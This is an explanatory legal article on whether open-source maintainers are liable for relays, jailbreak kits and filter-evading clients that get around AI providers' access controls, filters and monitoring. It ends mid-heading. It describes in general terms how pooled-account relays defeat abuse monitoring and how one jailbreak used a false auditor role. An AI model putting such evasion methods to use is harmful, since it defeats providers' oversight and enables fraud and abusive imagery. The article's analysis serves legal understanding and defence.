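# Liability of open-source maintainers whose tools get around AI providers' safeguards

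## What are these tools, and who makes, runs and uses them?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ("providers") keep their strongest AI models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Customers either pay a flat monthly subscription or connect a program through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Providers set terms on who may have an account, where and for what, and build controls into the service to enforce them.

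Much open-source software, which anyone may read, copy, change and run, has been built around these services. Much of it is routine infrastructure, but some of it lets people use a model that the provider's rules deny them, or get output that the provider meant to block. Volunteers and small teams write much of this code and seldom know who runs it. When somebody uses it to run up a stranger's bill or make abusive images, lawyers have to consider whether the person who published the code should also be liable.

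### Safeguards

A safeguard is a provider's control on who may use a model or on what the model will produce. Controls on access include account registration, country restrictions and usage limits. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the company offers no commercial access to its Claude models in China, for national security reasons. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI threatens to suspend accounts that access or resell its API from unsupported countries. The paper also notes that official terms forbid customers to resell their keys, the secret strings that identify a paying account.

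Providers control output through filters, refusals and monitoring. A filter is a separate program that checks the prompt or the answer and blocks what it recognises as forbidden. A refusal comes from the model itself, which the provider has trained to decline certain requests. In monitoring, the provider searches its traffic for signs of abuse, either during use or afterwards, and closes accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes all three at Google, which disables malicious accounts and uses what it learns from them to update its filters and models.

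The difference matters for any later argument about harm, because someone who gets round a country restriction receives an answer the provider would have sold to a customer elsewhere, while a filter blocks answers the provider did not want to give anybody.

### Four kinds of tool

A plain gateway routes requests to AI models through keys its user is entitled to use. A company with several teams and providers uses one so that its programmers need only one address and its accountants get one set of figures. LiteLLM is a widely used example. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, writes that companies typically use gateways to store repeated answers and cut their token costs. Gateways are a target for thieves because they hold the keys to every model behind them, and Microsoft (2026) advises companies to guard them like any other critical infrastructure.

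An account-sharing relay pools accounts or subscriptions and passes many people's requests through them, so that the provider sees only the relay. In the Chinese market it is usually called a "transfer station". The code of a relay and the code of a gateway can look much alike, since both collect credentials and give the user a single address. Google Threat Intelligence Group put them in one category and said that such tools make the resale of unauthorised access possible "when used maliciously". Zhang and colleagues distinguished the two mainly by whose credentials carry the request. They classed a service as an ordinary channel if users bring their own key or the service discloses its route to the provider, and as a "shadow API" if the middleman supplies the credentials, hides the route and sells into restricted regions. This distinction depends on how people operate the software, and a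 maintainer may have no control over which category an installation falls into.

A jailbreak kit is a set of published prompts or programs meant to make a model produce output that its provider trained it to refuse or set filters to block. It can be as simple as a text file. Some jailbreaks need no kit. Google's analysts saw a hacking group tell a model that it was a senior security auditor, then ask for help finding flaws in routers.

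A filter-evading client is a program for using a hosted model, designed to defeat the model's content filter. Microsoft's lawsuit over misuse of its Azure OpenAI image service concerns such a program. Unlike a relay, such a client affects what output people can get from the model, though people also use it with someone else's API key.

Other software removes the refusals from open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, and no provider is in a position to stop it. A case reported by SiliconANGLE shows why such models appeal to attackers. A group suspected of links to China apparently ran open-weight models inside hacked cloud accounts, where no provider was monitoring what the models were used for.

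### One request, from user to provider

A programmer in a country where the provider does not sell can buy credit from a relay, whose operator issues the programmer a key. The programmer's coding tool then sends its prompts to the relay. A relay that works as advertised forwards each prompt to the provider under one of its pooled accounts and passes the answer back. The connection to the relay is encrypted, but *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this type of relay decrypts each request before forwarding it over a second connection. The operator can therefore read or change the prompt, send it to a different model, or edit the answer.

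The provider receives a relayed request from an account that appears to be in good standing. It has the whole prompt and produces the whole answer, so its filters and the model's refusals work as usual. A relay on its own does not jailbreak the model. But Markovic (2026) writes in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* that the provider cannot tell who or where the users are, and has more trouble enforcing region bans, tracking usage and spotting abuse.

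Pooling accounts weakens monitoring most, because much of it depends on connecting one request with another. Innocuous questions from one person may together reveal a harmful plan, but a pool can spread them over many accounts and mix them with other people's requests. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, gives this mixing as the reason malicious use is hard to detect. Pooling also makes banning accounts less effective. The Hacker News (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one the company closed.

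Providers can detect signs that expose a relay, but those signs don't reveal who is behind it. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory on Chinese companies that use American models to train their own. The agencies tell providers to watch for signs such as subscriptions with usage out of proportion to their type, new accounts that go straight to their maximum, and traffic on the scale of a whole enterprise. Google's analysts add that providers can look for the network addresses of known aggregators.

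The programmer also cannot be sure which model a relay is supplying. Wu and colleagues bought access from 20 relays and compared the answers with those of the official services. They flagged nine for behaving differently from the advertised model, seven of them among the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two among the ten that charged the same or more. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The sample was not random and left out relays with no English interface or card payment, so it is a poor guide to the Chinese market. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model endpoints from three services popular with researchers, and 11 failed a test meant to recognise a model by its characteristic answers. One Gemini model scored about 84% on medical examination questions through Google's own API and about 37%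 through these services.

*China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security has also cautioned developers about privacy breaches and illicit trade in their data. End users who break a provider's rules may therefore also have their own data exposed or sold.

### The people involved

An author writes code. A maintainer controls a public code project, accepts changes and publishes releases, whether or not they wrote all the code. An operator runs the software as a service for others. An account seller supplies the pooled accounts or keys. A code host, such as GitHub, stores the project and offers it for download. An end user sends the prompts. One person may have several of these roles, but courts look at what a defendant did, so it helps to distinguish the roles even when newspaper reports treat them as one.

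The best-documented project is sub2api, the successor to Claude Relay Service. According to Markovic, a developer who goes by Wei-Shaw publishes both on GitHub. The current version manages users, bills each of them separately, turns subscriptions into API access and includes a feature for auditing prompts. No court is known to have ruled on Wei-Shaw or either project. Markovic doesn't attribute any of the relays in use to Wei-Shaw, and publishing relay software is different from running a relay. GitHub users have made more than 8,000 forks of sub2api, which are copies they can change and publish, so any of them could become a maintainer too.

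The project's GitHub page listed 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen sold access to AI models through relays, seven sold residential proxies, which send traffic through household internet connections so that it seems to come from a home, and two sold accounts for AI services. The other two were a delivery network for relay traffic and a reseller of image and video generation. The sponsorships show which businesses thought the software worth paying for, but what they prove about a maintainer's intent is a separate legal question.

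Those businesses form a supply chain with four layers, from merchants who collect raw accounts down to developers who buy cheap tokens, according to *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026). Lenhard came across the trade while working as an engineer on an AI gateway. One package on a price-comparison site offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or roughly $60. A reseller who paid list price would lose money at that discount. Willison (2026) gives the likely explanations: resellers exploit free trials, pass requests through other companies' unprotected support chatbots, or use stolen credit cards and reversed payments. Sharing a flat-rate subscription among many heavy users is a milder form of the same practice. The blockchain-tracing company Chainalysis surveyed 100 proxy services for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access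 to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40 took cryptocurrency.

The buyers include professors, students, technology workers, individual developers and hobbyists, according to the security company SOCRadar. Many live where the provider does not accept their payments, and they presumably want mostly the same things as paying customers elsewhere.

### Counting the relays

Two research groups have measured the trade in different ways. The security firm Team Cymru scanned the internet for relay servers and confirmed 10,867 over eight days, a number that later grew to more than 80,000. Markovic reports that 9,456 of the first 10,867 ran sub2api, 1,353 ran Claude Relay Service, and the other 58 ran something else. The servers were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them.

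According to these figures, a single pseudonymous maintainer's code ran on over 99% of the relays that Team Cymru found. A scan detects only the relays it is designed to recognise, so this figure may overstate the software's share of the whole market. The published total also does not separate commercial resellers from installations where one person may be sharing a subscription with a few friends.

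In traffic records, Team Cymru's researchers found that more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to one cluster of 304 relays hosted in the United States over eight days in late August 2026, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. Seventeen relays connected directly to Anthropic's API and sent it 58 times as much data as they received. The researchers thought this could fit large-scale automated querying, but they could not read the prompts or the answers, so they could not confirm distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A coding assistant that resends long files at every step and gets back a few changed lines would produce a similar ratio.

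Scott Fisher of Team Cymru called the whole ecosystem "designed explicitly to break the frontier model providers' T&Cs". That fairly describes the business of selling pooled subscriptions in regions the providers have banned, but as the other measurement shows, it less obviously describes every piece of code the business uses.

Zhang and colleagues examined 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL, and found 92 projects that called a commercial language model. Of these, 21 sent their requests to at least one shadow service. The researchers then searched GitHub for those services' web addresses, added any new addresses they found, and repeated the search until no more appeared. They found 17 services in the code of 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services had shut down by the time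 of writing. The method finds only researchers who published their code with the address left in it, so the true number of users must be larger, by an unknown amount.

Eleven of the 17 services ran on open-source systems, mainly OneAPI and its fork NewAPI. Willison also names these two programs as the resellers' favourites, and calls both legitimate products for spreading requests over a pool of credentials. They function as plain gateways, or very nearly. Zhang and colleagues point out that features such as key management and onward distribution make resale and abuse easier, but a company with a dozen departments has ordinary reasons to want the same features. The software is dual-use, with substantial lawful uses as well as harmful ones, which makes OneAPI a harder case than a tool whose main selling point is turning subscriptions into something its operator can share out.

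### What people do with them

The evidence is firmest for stolen access, because victims are billed for the usage. Security researchers call it LLMjacking and have documented cases since mid-2024. Sysdig defines it as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted models through compromised credentials or exposed connections. Wiz's *LLMjacking via Laravel exploitation* describes an incident in which attackers used an open-source program, OAI Reverse Proxy, to manage access to several compromised accounts without revealing the underlying credentials.

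By late 2026 the practice had become a trade. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated for its clients. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the group's finding that fraudulent charges in some cases passed $100,000 in a single day. It also describes a division of labour between the people who steal access and those who resell it through gateways that the researchers call "LLM Mixers". *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one reseller left a company with almost $1 million of model costs while the reseller's own customers paid about $60 a month for unlimited use. These are among the worst incidents handled by a firm that is called in for serious ones, so they are weak evidence about the typical relay.

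Region evasion is also well documented in Team Cymru's traffic data and the resellers' own advertising. It is less clear whether it breaks a law or only a company's policy, which can have very different consequences. Chainalysis describes a US government ban on Chinese users, but Anthropic presents the restriction as its own commercial policy, adopted for national security reasons.

Evidence on distillation comes mostly from the accusers. In the September 2026 advisory, the US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through transfer stations. An April 2026 White House memo, quoted by ASIS International, had already mentioned tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during a campaign it attributes to MiniMax,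 nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique used worldwide. The US agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful in research, but they object to its scale and the means of access. Outsiders cannot check the central claim because the logs that would prove it belong to the providers.

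Google's analysts reported that a China-linked hacking group, which had targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used the open-source tool Claude Relay Service to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, and used a second open-source project, CLIProxyAPI, for much the same purpose. This is good evidence that hackers used the software, but not that either project's maintainer knew them. Google also reported that Xanthorox, an underground service, advertised itself as an independent model while relying on jailbroken commercial ones. Google did not measure how common such jailbreaking is.

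Abusive images have the least public documentation of the five, apart from Microsoft's lawsuit. Cimpanu mentions relays that power "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, but gives no numbers. The harm to each person pictured may well be more serious than any financial loss from cloud charges.

### The basic legal terms

Liability is legal responsibility for a wrong, and it can be civil or criminal. In a civil case, the injured party sues for money or a court order to stop the conduct, and usually has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, generally including what the defendant knew or intended, and a conviction can mean prison. The same conduct can lead to both. Direct liability falls on the person who commits the wrong, such as a thief who logs in with a stolen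 key. Secondary liability is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. It can arise from inducement, which means actively encouraging others to commit the wrong, as shown by words or conduct.

A maintainer who only publishes code will therefore usually face a secondary claim, which depends on someone else having committed a wrong. That wrong is easy to identify when a key was stolen, but a student who lies about which country they live in may have done nothing worse than break a contract. Some statutes forbid trafficking in a prohibited tool, which means making, offering or supplying it, as distinct from using it. Under such a statute, the person who publishes the tool commits the wrong directly, and the claimant may not have to wait for anyone to misuse it.

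## Can a provider sue over unauthorised access or broken terms?

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people whose names it did not yet know over a scheme to make forbidden images with its hosted models. It accuses one person of controlling a published client, several of running a relay, another of keeping an adapted copy of the relay's code, and others of using the results. The case shows which claims a provider's lawyers think they can bring against people in each role. No court appears to have decided whether Microsoft's allegations are true.

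### The Azure image case

The service was Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft rents OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E, to business customers. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) says the company noticed in late July 2024 that somebody was making prohibited images with API keys stolen from its customers. Microsoft does not know how the thieves got all of the keys. The complaint alleges systematic theft from several companies, while Microsoft's blog post *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes credentials that customers had exposed and the group had scraped from public sources.

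The scheme used two programs. De3u, a filter-evading client, gave people a simple page for requesting images, tried to stop the service from rewriting their prompts, and told them when the filter had rejected one. The other program, oai-reverse-proxy, relayed requests from de3u to Azure under the stolen keys, saved the finished images on a rented server in Virginia and sent them back to the user. Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. In the incident described earlier, Wiz found attackers using an open-source program also named oai-reverse-proxy.

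The amended complaint names four people. Microsoft alleges that Arian Yadegarnia, of Iran, controlled de3u's source repository and website and held stolen Azure keys. It alleges that Alan Krysiak, of the United Kingdom, and Phát Phùng Tấn, of Vietnam, held versions of the relay set up for Azure and other companies' services, along with stolen credentials. Ricky Yuen, of Hong Kong, allegedly kept a version of the relay's code on GitHub, adapted for Google's cloud, and held what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Another defendant, in Austria, and seven alleged end users remain unnamed. Three of those users got into the service but apparently made nothing that broke its content rules. Microsoft sued them because several of its claims concern unauthorised access and do not depend on the images.

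Microsoft has dropped its civil claims against the person it connects with the original relay repository, who it says lives in Illinois. It says it did so to avoid complications if a criminal case ran alongside the civil one. It dropped the claims "without prejudice", which means it can bring them again. The suit still names people who allegedly ran or adapted versions of the relay. Microsoft's decision offers other maintainers little reassurance, since it still lists the Illinois resident as a member of the alleged criminal enterprise.

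Microsoft's complaint has seven counts, covering six kinds of claim. The allegations against Yuen are the most informative for maintainers, because Microsoft connects Yuen with a code repository and with Google's service but does not allege that Yuen accessed Azure.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Is Yuen included? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering the Azure computers without authorisation | No |
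| Copyright law (two counts) | Getting past technical protections, and supplying tools for doing so | Only for supplying tools |
| Lanham Act, a trademark law | Making or spreading images with Microsoft's mark in their hidden data | No |
| Racketeering law (RICO) | Running a joint enterprise through wire fraud and fraud with access credentials | Yes |
| Trespass to chattels | Interfering with Microsoft's computers | No |
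| Tortious interference | Disrupting Microsoft's contracts with the customers whose keys the group used | No |

Microsoft left Yuen out of every claim that depends on entering its computers. The two remaining claims against Yuen are for supplying tools and for acting together with others. But even Yuen is accused of more than publishing code. In the racketeering count, Microsoft also alleges that Yuen provided money and infrastructure, and that some or all of the suppliers sold access. In a general paragraph, it alleges that every defendant aided and abetted the others.

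### Where the case stands

The court gave Microsoft a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, and Microsoft used them to seize a website. Courts grant such orders before trial to prevent further harm, and the orders do not settle who is liable. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a running list with entries up to June 2026, records the seizure in this case but no judgment, settlement or arrest. Its entries for two other operations include later arrests or prison sentences, so probably nothing comparable had happened here.

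If the defendants never appear, the case may well end in a default judgment, which a court can grant when nobody contests the claims. An earlier Microsoft suit in the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, ended in one. In *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2021), the judge adopted a recommendation that nobody had objected to and granted a permanent injunction. A default judgment here would bind the defendants, but other maintainers would learn little about the law from it.

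However, Microsoft has benefited considerably from the suit without a ruling. It says the first filing helped it learn who was involved, and that members of the group began blaming one another once the court papers became public. Losing a website or a pseudonym in the first month could matter more to a volunteer maintainer than winning the case two years later.

A court also needs jurisdiction over the defendants, most of whom live abroad. Microsoft points to the server in Virginia and to the group's use of .org and .net domains, which are managed by companies in Reston, Virginia. The server is a conventional basis for jurisdiction, but the domain argument would extend to many open-source projects that have no other connection to Virginia.

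### What counts as unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, is a criminal statute that also allows victims to sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out the usual civil claim. The claimant has to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Microsoft pleads a related provision that requires access without authorisation and resulting damage and loss. It counts the months its staff and lawyers spent investigating and the value of the service the group took.

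Courts disagree about which losses qualify under the CFAA. *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm* reports that in *Moxie v. Nielsen*, a dispute between pest-control companies over password-protected sales data, the appeals court counted losses beyond technological harm. That view would help a provider if a relay damaged nothing and the provider's main cost was finding out who ran it.

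Because the keys were stolen, "without authorisation" is the easy part of Microsoft's case to prove. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* gives a thief who logs in with someone else's password as the standard example of a person with no authorisation at all. It is much harder to say how the Act applies to someone who uses their own valid account in a way the provider forbids.

For years, many courts let website owners use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US hacking statute, to sue anyone who broke their terms of service. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) likens this practice to a "super-charged civil tort claim". The Supreme Court limited it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login to a licence-plate database and searched it for money. The search broke his department's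 rules, but the court held that it did not violate the CFAA, because he was entitled to obtain the same information for police work.

The court described the test as one of gates that are up or down. A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular part of it, and their purpose in entering makes no difference. The court did not decide what counts as a gate. As *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out, the justices stopped short of saying that only technical barriers count, so a provider can still argue that a contract term closes a gate.

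That argument has had a mixed reception. In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, academics planned to give job websites false information to test them for discrimination. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded in 2020 that merely violating terms of service is not a crime under the Act. A student who gives a false country to open an AI account looks rather like those academics. But the more a provider does to enforce its rule, such as blocking the student's country, checking documents or closing one of the student's earlier accounts, the more the restriction resembles a locked gate.

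### Blocked visitors and public pages

Two cases in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, show how the test works when a company tells a particular visitor to stay out.

Power Ventures ran a website that brought together people's contacts from several social networks. Facebook users let it into their accounts, and it used that access to send messages promoting itself. Facebook sent it a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power Ventures carried on from other addresses. In 2016 the court held that continuing after the letter was access without authorisation, even though the account holders had agreed to it. It also made clear that breaking terms of use does not by itself make access unauthorised.

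The operator of an account-sharing relay can easily end up in much the same position as Power Ventures by opening new accounts and continuing after the provider has written to the operator and blocked the relay. The owners of the pooled accounts may have consented, but their consent does not oblige the provider to serve the relay.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the data company hiQ had copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit took the view that copying public pages is not access "without authorisation", because nothing restricts access to them in the first place. Most hosted AI models require a login or a key, so the decision offers relay users little help. It might help the resellers who, as Willison suggested, pass requests through other companies' open support chatbots. Even then, a court could distinguish reading a page from making a company pay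 for computation.

A defendant who defeats a hacking claim can still lose on the contract. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that the trial court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement for scraping and using fake profiles, and that the case ended with an agreed judgment against hiQ of $500,000 and a permanent ban.

Jailbreaks raise a different problem, because the person typing the prompt is usually a legitimate customer. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, the argument for liability is that a jailbreak gives the user access to a part of the model that would otherwise have refused to help. Microsoft's service gives this argument some factual support, because only customers Microsoft has approved get full control over the content filters. An unapproved customer who defeats the filters has therefore taken control that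 Microsoft grants separately.

The comparison with restricted files is strained. A database has files that only some users may open, while the same model weights produce both the permitted answer and the forbidden one. A filter resembles a gate somewhat more than a refusal does, because it can block an output that the model would otherwise deliver. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* calls the Act's application to attacks on AI models a significant open question, and a provider that sued a paying customer on this theory alone would take a considerable risk.

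### Whether supplying code is access

A more basic defence for a maintainer is that the CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer, and publishing a program is not access. The Ninth Circuit strongly supported this defence in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on 4 August 2026.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorise this. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic so that Amazon could recognise and block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025. The trial judge found for Amazon in March 2026. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge relied on *Power Ventures* and on the letter Amazon had sent.

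The appeals court reversed that result because Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. All the traffic ran between Amazon and the user's own computer, so the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The court wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

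For these tools, then, where the software runs matters a great deal. A filter-evading client that runs on its user's computer and connects directly to the provider is close to Perplexity's browser. With a relay, the operator's server contacts the provider, so the operator is the natural defendant. A maintainer who publishes either program but runs neither is further from the provider's computers than Perplexity, which sent instructions throughout every shopping trip. The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision partly for this reason. It often advises programmers who worry about the CFAA even though they "merely create tools" for reaching websites in new ways.

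The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court was judging Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far, and it does not bind the court in Virginia where Microsoft sued. The judges also left open whether the result would differ if a company's servers contacted the website directly or its software acted with more autonomy. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw. A software trade association supported the request. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes the association as complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when a tool's operator is responsible for what the tool does.

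In 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets automatically. In comments printed with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls that RMG seems to have kept helping its customers after supplying the software, for instance by routing their requests through a range of IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. He thinks courts may now examine how much a supplier does for its users and hold it responsible past some point that nobody has yet defined.

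A maintainer who hosts a public copy of the relay, lends it accounts or manages the addresses it uses would count as continuing to help. Publishing updates is more ambiguous. A release that adds a menu language has nothing to do with anyone's access, but if the maintainer issues one hours after a provider blocks the tool, solely to restore the connection, the provider has a better argument that the maintainer is taking part.

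The CFAA separately forbids knowingly trafficking, with intent to defraud, in passwords or similar information that would let people into a computer without authorisation. Program code is not a password, but working stolen keys included in a repository are the kind of information this clause covers. California's computer-crime law, which also allows civil suits, goes further and covers anyone who knowingly and without permission provides a means of accessing a computer in violation of that law. A published tool fits that wording much better than the CFAA's, although somebody's access must still be unlawful. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the court read the California law as focused on the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

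If the user is the one who accesses the provider, the user is also the one who may be liable. The judges cited this risk of making ordinary people criminals as a reason to read the Act narrowly. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service.

### Has the maintainer agreed to anything?

A contract binds the people who made it. A provider suing a maintainer for breach has to show that the maintainer accepted its terms, usually by opening an account and ticking a box, and then did something those terms prohibit.

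Many maintainers will have accepted the provider's terms, because it is difficult to write a program that works with a subscription service, or to repair it when the service changes, without a subscription to test it on. But someone who only reviews other people's changes may never have opened an account, and a maintainer who tests with a friend's account has not agreed to the terms themselves. The provider would also have to link a pseudonym on a code-hosting site to a customer in its records.

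Whether publishing code breaks a provider's agreement depends on the agreement's wording. Microsoft's customer agreement, quoted in its complaint, forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations" in a product, rent it out, or use it to offer hosting to others. A maintainer who tries a filter-evading client on their own Azure account probably breaks the rule against workarounds, and an operator who sells access through an Azure account breaks the rule against renting or hosting. Uploading the client to a public website less clearly breaks either rule, because both cover what customers do with the product.

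Anthropic's consumer terms are broader. As they stood in early 2026, they prohibited subscribers from using its services by automated means, or helping another person to do so, unless they used an API key or had the company's explicit permission. In February 2026 Anthropic made clear in the documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, that logins from its Free, Pro and Max plans were for Claude Code and its own chat service. Using them in anyone else's product broke the consumer terms. The rule applied to a hobbyist's alternative client with one user as well as to a relay serving thousands. A subscriber who publishes such a client is arguably helping others use the service in a prohibited way, though a court might hesitate to find that posting code publicly helps any particular person.

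Microsoft's complaint describes its terms and codes of conduct over several pages but does not claim breach of contract, probably because the defendants used other people's keys and the agreements governing those keys were between Microsoft and the victims. A later case supports this reading. In 2026 Microsoft sued four people over fraudulent certificates that made malware look like trustworthy software, and this time it did claim breach of contract. internetcases' *Computer Crime* (2026) reports that two of those defendants had allegedly created more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft accounts of their own.

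Even a successful contract claim may be worth little against a volunteer. The usual remedy is compensation for the provider's loss, which is hard to measure when the maintainer paid for a subscription and used it for testing. The provider could claim the difference between flat-rate and metered prices for everyone who used the tool, but it would have to show that those people would otherwise have paid the metered price. A court order to stop would be more useful, and closing the maintainer's account would cost less than seeking either remedy.

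### Interfering with other people's contracts

A provider can try suing for tortious interference, which relies on what the users agreed to rather than what the maintainer agreed to. A person commits this civil wrong if they know of a contract between two others and intentionally disrupt its performance or cause one of them to break it, so that the other suffers a loss. The details vary between US states, and many also require the interference to be improper.

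Microsoft alleges that the group disrupted its agreements with the customers whose keys the group used, by running down the money in their accounts and making it harder for them to carry out their side of the agreement. The customers had done nothing intentionally wrong. This theory works only because the keys were stolen. When users willingly break their own agreements, the provider has to argue instead that the toolmaker induced the breach.

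Blizzard, which runs the online game *World of Warcraft*, made that argument against MDY Industries, which sold Glider, a program that played the game's early levels automatically. Blizzard's terms came to forbid such bots, and MDY knew it. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit found that undisputed facts established most of Blizzard's claim: the contracts existed, MDY knew about them and intentionally interfered with them, and Blizzard was harmed. But the court sent the claim back for trial because whether MDY's conduct was improper was still open to dispute. Blizzard's terms may not yet have banned bots when MDY created Glider, and MDY argued that the program helped players who had little time or limited use of their hands. MDY fared worse under copyright law's rules on circumvention, which the court considered separately.

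The case gives providers a real argument against toolmakers who have no contract with them. It is easy to prove that a maintainer knew of the terms when the project's own documentation discusses how providers ban accounts, and fairly easy to prove that the maintainer intended users to break them if the program exists mainly to share subscriptions. Most of the dispute would be about whether the maintainer acted improperly, which depends on facts such as motive, profit and the interests on each side. MDY was a business that sold its program. A volunteer who gives away a client so that blind users can read a chatbot's answers more easily has a much better case, even if the client breaks the same term, though sponsorship from account resellers would weaken that case.

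The provider may also struggle to prove causation. A reseller who has already bought hundreds of accounts intends to break the provider's terms whatever software is available, so the maintainer can argue that the program made the breach easier but did not cause it. That defence is weaker where the program is the only practical way to break the term, as with Glider, whose customers could hardly have automated the game without software like it.

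### Microsoft's facts without the stolen keys

Suppose a developer writes a client like de3u and a relay to go with it, publishes both, and runs neither for anyone else. Every user has a genuine Azure account and pays their own bill. Some use the client to get images that Microsoft's filter is meant to block.

The CFAA claim against the developer would probably fail. The users have valid keys, so Microsoft would have to persuade the court that defeating a filter amounts to entering a forbidden part of a computer. It would also have to show that the developer, who never connected to Azure on anyone's behalf, was the person who entered. Trespass to chattels would fail for a similar reason. It requires interference with somebody's property. The developer has not touched Microsoft's machines, and the users' requests are the paid traffic those machines are there to handle.

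The trademark claim would not apply to the developer either, since it concerns people who make or distribute images. It is odd even against them, because the hidden label accurately identifies Microsoft's service as the technology that produced the image. Microsoft therefore has to argue that viewers would take the label as a sign of its approval. Microsoft also alleges that the relay could remove the original label, and an image without the label cannot mislead anybody in this way.

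A racketeering claim requires a pattern of specified crimes. Microsoft pleads wire fraud and fraud with access credentials, both based on the stolen keys. Without stolen keys, it would need some other fraud, such as users opening accounts with false names and other people's credit cards. It would also have to show that the developer took part in running the enterprise, and publishing a program that criminals later used would not normally prove that.

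Microsoft could still claim tortious interference, but on a different ground. It could no longer allege that the developer had drained its customers' accounts, only that the developer had induced them to break the rule against working around technical limitations. The outcome would then depend on whether the developer acted improperly, as in *MDY*. A developer who advertised a client as a way to make sexual images of real people would have a weaker case on that question than one who wrote a client to stop the service from rewriting artists' prompts, although the two clients might share most of their code.

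Microsoft did not plead breach of contract, but that claim now becomes possible if the developer accepted its terms. If the developer had an Azure account and tested the client's evasion features on it, Microsoft has a straightforward claim over the testing and a weaker one over the publication.

The position changes if the developer also runs the relay for paying users, through accounts in the developer's own name. The developer's server then connects directly to Azure, and reselling the service breaches the customer agreement. If Microsoft withdraws permission by letter and closes the accounts, and the developer opens new ones and continues, *Power Ventures* supports a CFAA claim even without a stolen key.

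The copyright-law claim over supplying tools is the one count that remains against a developer who only publishes. Microsoft included Yuen in that count without alleging that Yuen had ever entered Azure, and showing that every user had a valid key is not by itself a defence.

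## Does anti-circumvention law cover AI safeguards?

Microsoft's claim over supplying tools rests on section 1201 of the US Copyright Act. Congress added it in 1998, through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), mainly to protect films, music and software sold behind digital locks. The section bans trafficking in tools as well as using them, so a maintainer can be liable before anyone misuses the tool. But the section protects copyrighted works, and AI providers mostly build safeguards to protect other things, such as their revenue, national security or the people whose faces appear in fake pictures.

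### What the section forbids

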